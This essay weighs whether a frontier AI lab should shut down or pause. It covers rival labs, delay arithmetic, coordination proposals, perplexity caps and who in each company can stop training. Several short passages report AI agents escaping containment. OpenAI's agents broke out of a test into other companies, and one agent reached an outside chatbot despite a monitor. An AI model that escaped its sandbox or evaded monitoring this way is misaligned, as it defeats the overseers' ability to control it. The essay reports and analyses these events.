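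Whether the other labs would then stop depends on whether they would rather slow down together or win, as it did for labs A and B. A rival that wanted to win would welcome the closure. A reader of Dickens's essay imagined being the head of another lab the day after. He would tell investors that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and would falsely claim that his own company, "EvilAI", had a new technique for building it safely. Someone willing to lie would then lead the race in place of the person who had quit for ethical reasons.

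That is a caricature, but parts of it are easy to imagine. Customers would need another supplier, and the rival would have good reason to advertise itself as the safe one. The labs still racing would also be less worried about the technology, on average, than the original group was. And a company that has closed can't threaten to start again if nobody follows its example. A pause with an end date would let the lab keep that bargaining power.

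Having one fewer competitor could also help in a more modest way. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* suggests that Anthropic's presence pushes OpenAI to release products with less care. Even a company that didn't care about extinction would want time to find bugs and security holes, and it can take more time when nobody is about to beat it to a launch. This argument holds even if nobody is moved by the sacrifice, but only if the next competitor is far enough behind, and the post puts Anthropic's effect on the speed of the field at only "at least a little".

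### How much time would a closure buy?

Even if nobody heeded the message, a closure might slow AI development. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin tells Anthropic's employees not to work on making its models more capable, arguing that the company's part in the race brings catastrophe sooner and makes it more likely. One commenter replies that Anthropic is "just the middleman" between investors who want to pay for AI research and researchers who want to do it for money. If one company disappeared, the commenter argues, the same people and funds would meet somewhere else, and the other labs would lobby harder against regulation.

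Others in the debate think this overestimates the rest of the industry. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Many researchers had already experimented with the idea, but other companies invested heavily in it only after OpenAI succeeded. If most companies are following a few leaders, they might take much longer to find the next idea without them. One participant guessed that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, the most powerful AI would arrive five to ten years later.

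It is hard to tell from how closely other labs follow the leader whether they could make the same advances themselves. A lab that copies every advance within three months will look three months behind, whether it would have needed four months or four years to make the advance itself. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies "setting the pace". That fits the view that the others follow, but it also means that if either company closed, the other would still be at the front.

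The length of the delay depends largely on how much of the closed lab ends up with its rivals. Suppose four equal labs do all the important research, learn freely from one another, and are 24 months away from a dangerous kind of AI. If one closes and none of its staff, ideas or computing power reaches the other three, research continues at 75% of the old speed. The remaining work then takes 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32 months, a delay of eight months. If half of what the lab had goes to its rivals, research continues at 87.5% of the old speed and the work takes about 27.4 months, a delay of about 3.4 months.

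| Share of the closed lab that moves to rivals | Speed of research afterwards | Time needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 32.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Half | 87.5% | 27.4 months | 3.4 months |
| Four fifths | 95% | 25.3 months | 1.3 months |
| All | 100% | 24.0 months | None |

This example favors closing because it assumes that labs share their research. Real labs keep many of their methods secret, so a rival may lose little when another lab's research ends, while gaining its best people. Suppose instead that the closing lab is 24 months from the dangerous AI and its nearest rival, working alone, is 26 months away. If the rival's speed stays the same, closing delays the dangerous AI by two months. If the closure lets the rival work 20% faster, the rival needs only 26 ÷ 1.2 = 21.7 months, and the dangerous AI arrives more than two months earlier than if the lab had stayed open.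 A speed-up of just over 8% would cancel the delay.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two examples, since labs do learn from one another's products. The effect of closing a lab would then depend heavily on what its staff did next. A reader of *A frontier AI company should shut down* thought that most of the value of closing Anthropic would come from its researchers refusing to do similar work elsewhere, and that this alone would be a meaningful slowdown. Some would surely refuse, but others might start a new lab with good intentions, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post, claims that this "has literally never happened before" and satirically recommends it.

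Computers are harder to keep out of the race than people, who can refuse to work for another lab. Some of Anthropic's computing power came from xAI, according to readers of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, so part of what Anthropic gave up could go back to a competitor. AI is also taking over more of the research. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, and the company thinks large-scale progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources". If that is right, a researcher's refusal will delay progress less each year, and where the chips go will matter more.

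The government might also decide who gets the lab's assets. One reader of Dickens's essay expected the United States to demand the lab's trained models, chips and research on national security grounds, and give them to a government programme or a well-connected company. Another put the chance of avoiding this at about 50%, while admitting to not having thought about it much, and doubted that officials could build an organisation as good as the leading labs. A seizure would still remove much of the delay if the models went to a competent rival. It would also mean that the government had taken the technology very seriously but chosen to keep developing it, the opposite of what the closure was meant to signal.

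### Losing the safety research

A closed lab can't study how to make AI safe. In May, Anthropic (2026) repeated its long-held view that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. Dickens answers that companies' current research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A lab could also stay open only for safety work, choosing research that doesn't need new models, studying the models it already has, or making deals with other companies for access to theirs.

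Those deals may be hard to get, because a rival has little reason to show its best system to people who have just called it a threat to humanity. There is also some evidence for Anthropic's side. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. But if AI comes to do most safety research, a lab with old models will make slower progress on that research.

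A commenter under Samin's post defends labs like Anthropic with rough figures. If the world spends $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, a company that adds $1 billion to each multiplies safety spending by 11 and raises capabilities spending by only 0.5%, so it speeds up safety far more. This assumes that the company splits its budget about evenly, which is doubtful for a business that has to pay for frontier training runs. The reply in the thread is that safety progress may not keep pace with spending anyway. If each insight depends on an earlier one that nobody has had yet, the field needs time more than money, and a company that shortens the time available does harm even if its safety team is excellent.

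Dickens's side only has to show that the research is worth less than the time and attention a closure would bring. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence helps Dickens's case, though a defender of the lab could take it as a reason to do more research.

### Stopping without closing

Many of Dickens's readers wondered why the company had to close. Under *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a commenter called Alex319 proposed that a lab stop building new models but keep serving the ones it has. The lab would no longer be working towards riskier systems, and its owners might conceivably agree because it would still have income. Aleksei Khvostov added outside audits and a large shift of money into safety research, and asked whether the world needs "an exit from the company, or an exit from the race". Leaving the race would achieve nearly everything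 Dickens wants from a closure, and a company that stopped building new models while its customers were still paying would be harder to mistake for a failed business.

A lab could stop at several points. One reader of the essay suggested that Anthropic stop at its Mythos 5 generation, or make that generation its last round of pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Later releases would come only from post-training, which shapes how the pre-trained model behaves and reasons. The same reader noted that labs can make a model much more capable in post-training, and that reinforcement learning, the part that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, seems especially likely to encourage worrying behaviour. A lab that gave up pre-training might do more reinforcement learning instead. Another proposal was to work only on making existing models more reliable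 and harder to misuse. That would be useful, but people can also leave a more reliable model to do bigger jobs unsupervised.

A lab that froze its models might not stay in business for long. According to Anthropic, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If that continued for a year, rivals' models would handle tasks eight times as long as the frozen lab's could, and most customers would have left. The lab would have had a year or so of income and safety research before it closed or ended the freeze.

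A shorter stop avoids this. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that Anthropic halt work on stronger models for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders check that it has stopped, and ask the other labs to join. The author doubts that Meta, xAI or the Chinese labs could catch up much in that time. A lone pause is also legally simpler than a joint one because, as Felstead explains, antitrust law is mainly a problem for companies that agree to stop together. Critics mainly worried that Anthropic could use a pause as a signal only once, a concern much like Karnofsky's about crying wolf.

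### When would the critics agree to stop?

Some people oppose closing a lab today but say they would support it later. Dickens asks them what they are waiting for, how they will know when it has happened, and why anyone should trust them to follow through.

Several people have said, at least in part, what they would wait for. One critic of the three-month pause thought it would have a better chance once more researchers at more labs were worried. Readers of Dickens's essay wanted other "visceral signs of AI danger" first, so the public would understand what the company was afraid of. Someone else would wait until labs have an AI that can do the job of an AI researcher, when the people it replaces could move into safety work. Dickens thinks this is too late, because such a system might improve itself beyond anyone's control while politicians were still working out what was happening.

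Waiting has another drawback, which *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* describes well. It takes the view that Anthropic would stop at some level of danger. But before the danger is clear, there will be a period when a training run only *might* go badly wrong and a worse developer is still training. A lab that needs to be sure of the danger before it stops will keep training throughout that period. If AI is also doing more of the research by then, closing the lab may delay progress less than it would have a year earlier.

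Some of what the critics asked for in June has since happened. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into other companies, and senior researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly how worried they are. Neither event proves that a lab should close, but anyone who objected in June that it was too early should now be able to say what is still missing.

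## The case that only joint or government limits matter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think defenders and critics of quitting are both mostly wrong to assume that the head of a lab can do a good deal about how the race ends. On the book's website, *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* uses Sam Altman as the example. If Altman tried to shut down OpenAI tomorrow, the company and Microsoft would oppose him, and might well replace him with someone more interested in revenue. If OpenAI did close, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or some other company or country would "destroy the world in its stead".

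This is the replacement argument in both its versions, but made by people who want the labs stopped, while defenders of staying use the same facts to argue for keeping a careful person in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares think that such a person has "little power to make things better", so they see little point in staying either. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt and impose it on the labs. They reject any plan that would fail if Altman said no, and think policymakers should give lab heads no veto and consult people who understand chips, data centres and the monitoring of other countries. They also personally distrust most of these executives. If a government really needs one lab leader's help, they suggest Demis Hassabis, with low confidence.

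One lab can't stop the others for good, but any delay from closing it would give governments more time to negotiate a worldwide halt. A leader might also make the halt more or less likely. Suppose joint limits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, and one leader's choice changes the chance of getting them by 2 points. The choice then changes the risk by 0.2 points, which is 16 million deaths on average if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. So even if only joint limits can solve the problem, a leader's choice still matters unless it hardly affects the chance of getting them.

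### "You could just slow down"

Many people in the labs hold a milder view, that they would gladly slow down but not alone. Hassabis and Dario Amodei discussed this at Davos in January 2026, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Amodei expected AI to match Nobel laureates across many fields by about 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AI having all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He thought an even slower pace might be good, though it would take "some coordination that is hard". Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline.

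The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, replied that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei answered that the United States' adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. If the country stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out.

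That week, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company were willing to join. He replied "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post quoting the journalist Robert Wright. The question was about every major company, while Amodei's difficulty was mainly with China. The more companies and countries a leader wants to join first, the less likely the leader will ever have to keep the promise.

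In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder). In September, Pachocki wrote that voluntary safety commitments should become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). The same month, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to a voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui noted that getting the rivals to agree might be difficult (2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

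Amodei's September essay proposed that outside monitors work inside the labs, that American companies accept capability limits with compulsory checkpoints, and that governments then try to extend the system to the rest of the world. 罗 (2026) reported in the *Beijing News* article *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei in public, and that Hassabis called the essay a step in the right direction. The heads of four of the main American labs had now spoken favourably in public about slowing down together, but this was evidently not enough to produce an agreement.

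### The letter from inside the labs

Employees had made their own appeal on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies. In a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, they wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

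The letter had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and later reached 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz described SpaceX's AI division as conspicuously missing. He also reproduced a rough count from the first evening of how much of each company's staff had signed.

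| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Axios took it as an acknowledgement that no lab is in a position to slow down alone, but the signatories made the weaker claim that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. A lab under that pressure can still slow down, as OpenAI showed that summer when it paused some of its training. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally", which is a claim about willingness rather than ability.

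Soares thought the letter too soft. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance of 90% or more. If engineers disagreed similarly about a bridge's safety, he argued, someone would close it immediately, and it would look bad for the engineers to begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. But he welcomed the admission that society might need to buy time. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate and allowed many more important people to sign. He is probably right, but it also meant that someone could sign the letter and keep training the next model. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, and both Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger are on it. Coxon left Anthropic less than two months later, while Hubinger stayed.

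### What Anthropic has promised to do if others are careful

Anthropic has written down some of its conditions in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a short list of commitments that depend on its competitors. It kept these commitments after dropping its general promise to pause.

| If Anthropic has... | It promises to... |
|---|---|
| a highly capable model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
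| strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | be at least as safe as those competitors, and delay if necessary |
| strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy for the same cost or less | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Roughly, a model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

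The first promise could require Anthropic to sacrifice its whole lead. But the lead also limits how long the delay can last, and Amodei has said that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The second promise applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, and a single lab too secretive to provide strong evidence of this is enough to release Anthropic from it. Suppose there are four competitors, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will have the evidence for all four only 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time.

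Neither promise to delay covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation people usually mean when they say a lab can't stop alone. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

A lab that promises to slow down if others do gives up very little until the others act. Whether the promise helps depends on what the labs want. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither lab could rely on the other's promise without some means of enforcement. If both labs most want to slow down together, they can both make the promise sincerely and still keep racing while each waits for the other to start.

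We can learn more from what leaders give up before anyone else has agreed. OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September, and later said it did so "at a real competitive cost". 罗 reports that Altman also decided against taking the company public in 2026 because there was still so much safety work to do. Neither decision shows that OpenAI would accept a long pause, but each required it to give up more than an offer to join one would.

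### Limits on how capable a model may be

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

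They favour a limit based on perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training and before any later training. If the model always gives the word that comes next a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. If that probability rises to 1 in 10, its perplexity falls to 10. In general, if a model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). The limit would forbid labs to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

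Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although they give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work on shared measures but doubted that the measure OpenAI had used could support a limit by itself. It misses what models learn later from reinforcement learning, including much of their ability to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan also thinks that labs could easily game the measure and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

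Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would get around such a cap. He compared downloadable models with the same perplexity over time. Their scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading labs, a year under the cap would bring about as much progress as six months without one, with a range of four to nine months. Ivanov isn't sure it would, and he treats halving the speed as the most a cap could achieve, since labs would put more effort into whatever it didn't restrict. Even so, halving the speed of AI progress for a year would delay it by about six months, far more time than any lab has given up alone.

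Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. OpenAI could have named a first limit for itself and invited its rivals to match it. Until a lab names one, nobody can tell whether the limit would stop any planned training run.

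### Who would check?

A lab that promises to slow down if others do needs to know whether they have. Anthropic admits in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Rivals have little reason to show it their unreleased models, and agreements between competitors may also raise antitrust problems.

Even a lab's own staff can struggle to stop a training run on time. The September pause at OpenAI followed an incident in which an agent, supposedly cut off from the live internet, managed to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 罗, OpenAI's warning system detected this within 15 minutes, but the run didn't shut down automatically as the emergency plan required. Staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. An outside inspector would need access to records like these, not just the company's published score, to tell whether a lab was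 keeping to its limits. Amodei's plan to put monitors inside the labs would help with this, but only in labs that let them in.

Yudkowsky and Soares's interest in chips and data centres suggests another approach, limiting computing power, since data centres are hard to hide. But labs keep learning to do more with the same computers. A researcher at the testing organisation METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks these gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research, and so prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure. An agreement would probably need to limit both.

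Governments could demand access that rivals can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans for regulation that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman had published by the summer of 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee. Altman suggested a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

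All three plans include outside testing before a model reaches the public. That would be too late for some dangers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model that escaped in July was still unreleased. Rules would also have to cover training and use inside the lab, as the capability limits in Amodei's later plan might.

Critics also worry that big labs would write rules that only big labs could afford to follow. 罗 is similarly suspicious of the calls for a slowdown, which come from the leading companies. The worry is fair for expensive licensing but applies less well to a cap on capability, because a lab at the cap would have to wait while those behind it caught up.

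For now, the people who might impose limits are mostly asking each other to do it. The employees appealed to the US government, whose Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause in September. In a letter from the same month, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to organise coordinated efforts to pace AI, which they called "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe.

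### What an agreement would gain or lose if a lab left

If a careful lab closed, there would be one fewer party to persuade, but that lab would probably have been the easiest to persuade. Suppose an agreement needs four labs, and the most willing has a 95% chance of signing while the others each have a 70% chance, independently. The chance that all four sign is 33% (0.95 × 0.7³). If the most willing lab closed and nothing else changed, the chance that the other three all sign would be only slightly higher, at 34% (0.7³).

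How the others respond matters much more. If the closure alarms them enough that each has an 80% chance of signing, the chance of an agreement rises to 51%. If they lose interest without the willing lab to press them, and each has only a 65% chance of signing, the chance of an agreement falls to 27%.

This matters most for Anthropic. Its employees supplied a little under half of the July signatures, and in June it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism. It can also publish its own training figures and let monitors in, which gives other labs and governments an example to copy. Former employees could still campaign after a closure, and might be more believable without a company to protect, but they couldn't set that example.

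Yudkowsky and Soares would be less sorry to lose such an advocate. They expect lab heads to object loudly to any plan that would work. If they are right, a lab that helps write the rules may get an agreement sooner by making it too weak to work. Amodei's proposals go further than most companies would like, but he wants to pace development, while Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt it.

If a leader resigns and the lab stays open, an agreement on limits would still involve the same number of parties, and the successor will have a large say in whether the lab signs. Once a law binds every lab, who runs each one should matter less, so a leader who favours limits would give up less by leaving after governments had settled the terms. But nobody has set a date for that, and a leader who waits for it could wait indefinitely.

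## Whether a lab's leader has the power to stop it

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that Sam Altman could close OpenAI even if he tried. If the same is true of every lab, leaders who say they have no choice are right, and there isn't much point in arguing whether they should stop.

Lab heads can stop some work for a while. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice under Altman, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks under Dario Amodei. Both still have their jobs. But nobody has tried a year-long pause or a closure, either of which would hurt investors and staff far more.

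### Who could get in the way

A company's board can dismiss a chief executive who stops work against its wishes, but the directors might also agree to a halt. Suppose a lab's engineers tell the board that the next model has a 50% chance of escaping their control, and that an escape would have a 50% chance of wiping out humanity. Going ahead would mean a 25% chance that the directors die along with everyone else, and most people would refuse that risk. Real warnings are much vaguer, so a board usually has to decide how far to trust whoever gives them.

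At many technology companies, a controlling owner holds special shares with extra votes and can replace the directors. A leader who is also the controlling owner has little to fear from the board, while any other leader needs the owner's support. Investors without control can sell their shares, sue, or refuse to put in more money. Refusing does the most harm to a lab that spends more than it earns. Staff rarely have enough votes to affect a decision, but they can leave, and whoever hires them gains much of the lab's knowledge.

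Labs have also committed large sums to the companies that supply their computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents show $417 billion in future leases of computers and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. SpaceX, a rival, has a contract to provide Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (Axios, 2026).

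During a six-month pause, Anthropic would still owe $7.5 billion on the SpaceX contract alone. But a lab that stops training new models can still sell the ones it has, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. So the bills are a much better argument against closing the company than against pausing for a few months. If Anthropic did close, its suppliers could rent the same machines to other labs or use them for their own labs.

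The American government has no obvious power to make a company train a new model. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, but nobody has tested whether it could force a lab to resume research it had given up. Officials could also help a leader who wanted to stop. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated terms for OpenAI's 2025 restructuring that require its nonprofit to focus on safety.

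### Is it legal to halt a profitable business?

Directors who decide to stop are usually legally safe if they can explain why. Delaware law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, and Delaware courts generally won't second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on decent information and with no personal stake in the result. Fear that a product could do enormous damage and lead to equally large lawsuits is an ordinary business reason for holding it back.

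Directors of an ordinary company face more legal risk if they say they are sacrificing shareholders' money to benefit everyone else. In a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware judge held that directors of a for-profit company can't deliberately run it without regard to its value to shareholders. A board worried about extinction could argue that shareholders would die too, but no court has ruled on that defence.

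A public benefit corporation gives its directors more discretion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law protects their decision if they are well informed and have nothing to gain personally, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The same protection applies whether they halt a training run or continue it.

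OpenAI has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. Under its agreement with the attorneys general, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. On paper, they can therefore stop for safety more easily than the directors of any other large lab.

Dissolving a company is harder than pausing its work. In Delaware, the board normally has to approve the dissolution, and then shareholders with a majority of the votes have to approve it too. A leader who controls most of the votes can meet the second requirement alone. Altman doesn't control most of OpenAI's votes, so he would probably need the support of investors such as Microsoft to close it.

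### Who can dismiss whom

The table gives the position at the main American labs in December 2026.

| Lab | Leader | Who can dismiss the leader | Whose support a long halt would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | Pichai and Alphabet's board |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Altman and the board |
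| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of which an independent trust elects | Amodei, the board and probably most of the founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody, unless Zuckerberg's own votes allow it | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX's AI division | Elon Musk | Nobody, unless Musk's own votes allow it | Musk |

The head of Google DeepMind has the least freedom. Pichai could dismiss Kavukcuoglu, and Pichai answers to the board of Alphabet, where Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have for years held just over half of the votes. DeepMind could therefore sustain a long halt only if Page and Brin tolerated it.

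At OpenAI, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company. The Foundation also has a safety committee that can veto decisions affecting safety (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whose research with Idan Reiter is the subject of the article, doesn't expect the directors to do anything drastic soon. Nearly every member of the Foundation's board also sits on the company's board, which Fried says Altman selected. Critics see this as weak oversight, but a friendly board would help Altman if he ever wanted a long pause.

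Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's five seats are for people with no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, said it would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. It now has that power, so directors it chose could in principle dismiss Amodei. They could also back him if he paused. The trustees can't order a pause themselves, because Anthropic's filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out.

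Amodei and the six other founders jointly control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote it, so Amodei needs at least three others on his side. If they can't agree, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A pause that split the founders could therefore hand the decision to the public investors, who could lose a great deal of money from a pause.

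An early critic argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust. Mowshowitz reads the new documents as still allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule it. If he is right, the trust could not easily force out a leader whom both groups supported. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

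Zuckerberg and Musk have much simpler positions. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that Zuckerberg has super-voting shares in Meta. They give him around three fifths of the votes. He can replace directors who oppose him and dismiss Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI unit. Musk had 85.1% of the votes at SpaceX before it listed. Fortune (2026) reported that only holders of a special class of SpaceX shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he controls that class.

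### What the stock-market listings changed

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 (Wiredesk, *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders*, 2026).

Anthropic's listing gave Wall Street less formal say over whether the lab can stop. In June, Gioino described what Fried called a "kill switch", which would let a large enough majority of investors end the trust and remove its directors. Fried liked this because it would stop the trustees from going too far. Since the listing, the founders have held the deciding vote, although together they own only about a tenth of the company. Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares that they generally couldn't affect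 the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

But the listing also made Anthropic easier to sue. Shareholders normally need 2% of a Delaware benefit corporation's shares to sue its directors for failing to balance its interests properly. That stake would have been worth about $20 billion at Anthropic's June value of almost $1 trillion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Many investors could now sue Amodei's board over a long pause, though the judge would probably side with the board.

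Investors could also complain that a pause wasn't what Anthropic had led them to expect. Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that Anthropic would let outside evaluators in on its own, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. Anthropic disclosed its six-week delay about a month later, so this position evidently doesn't prevent short delays, but a year-long pause would be much harder to reconcile with it.

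### The leaders who can't blame a board

Zuckerberg and Musk can't say that they would lose their posts if they ordered a pause. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause at every lab, and in September 2026 he publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. If he ordered SpaceX to stop training new models, shareholders couldn't overturn the order without his votes. Both men can still make the company version of the replacement argument, that rivals would pull further ahead. That could well be true, but it wouldn't prevent either of them from ordering a stop.

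The leaders of Meta and SpaceX are the freest to stop, but a pause at either lab would probably do less to slow the industry if OpenAI and Anthropic are setting its pace. Amodei's position at Anthropic is fairly secure as long as most of the other founders support him. Altman has less formal protection at OpenAI, but he has already survived one attempt to remove him, which may deter another.

### Five days in November 2023

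In 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and had no duty to make money for its investors. Altman sat on it with the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other three directors came from outside the company. They were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

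That autumn, Sutskever wrote the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever later testified that he thought the board should dismiss Altman, and that he hadn't shown Altman the memo because he thought Altman would make the discussions disappear. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that Sutskever hadn't checked some of the most serious claims with the people involved.

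On Friday 17 November, the three outside directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman in a video call and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who then resigned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had about a minute's warning. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Sutskever has since called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

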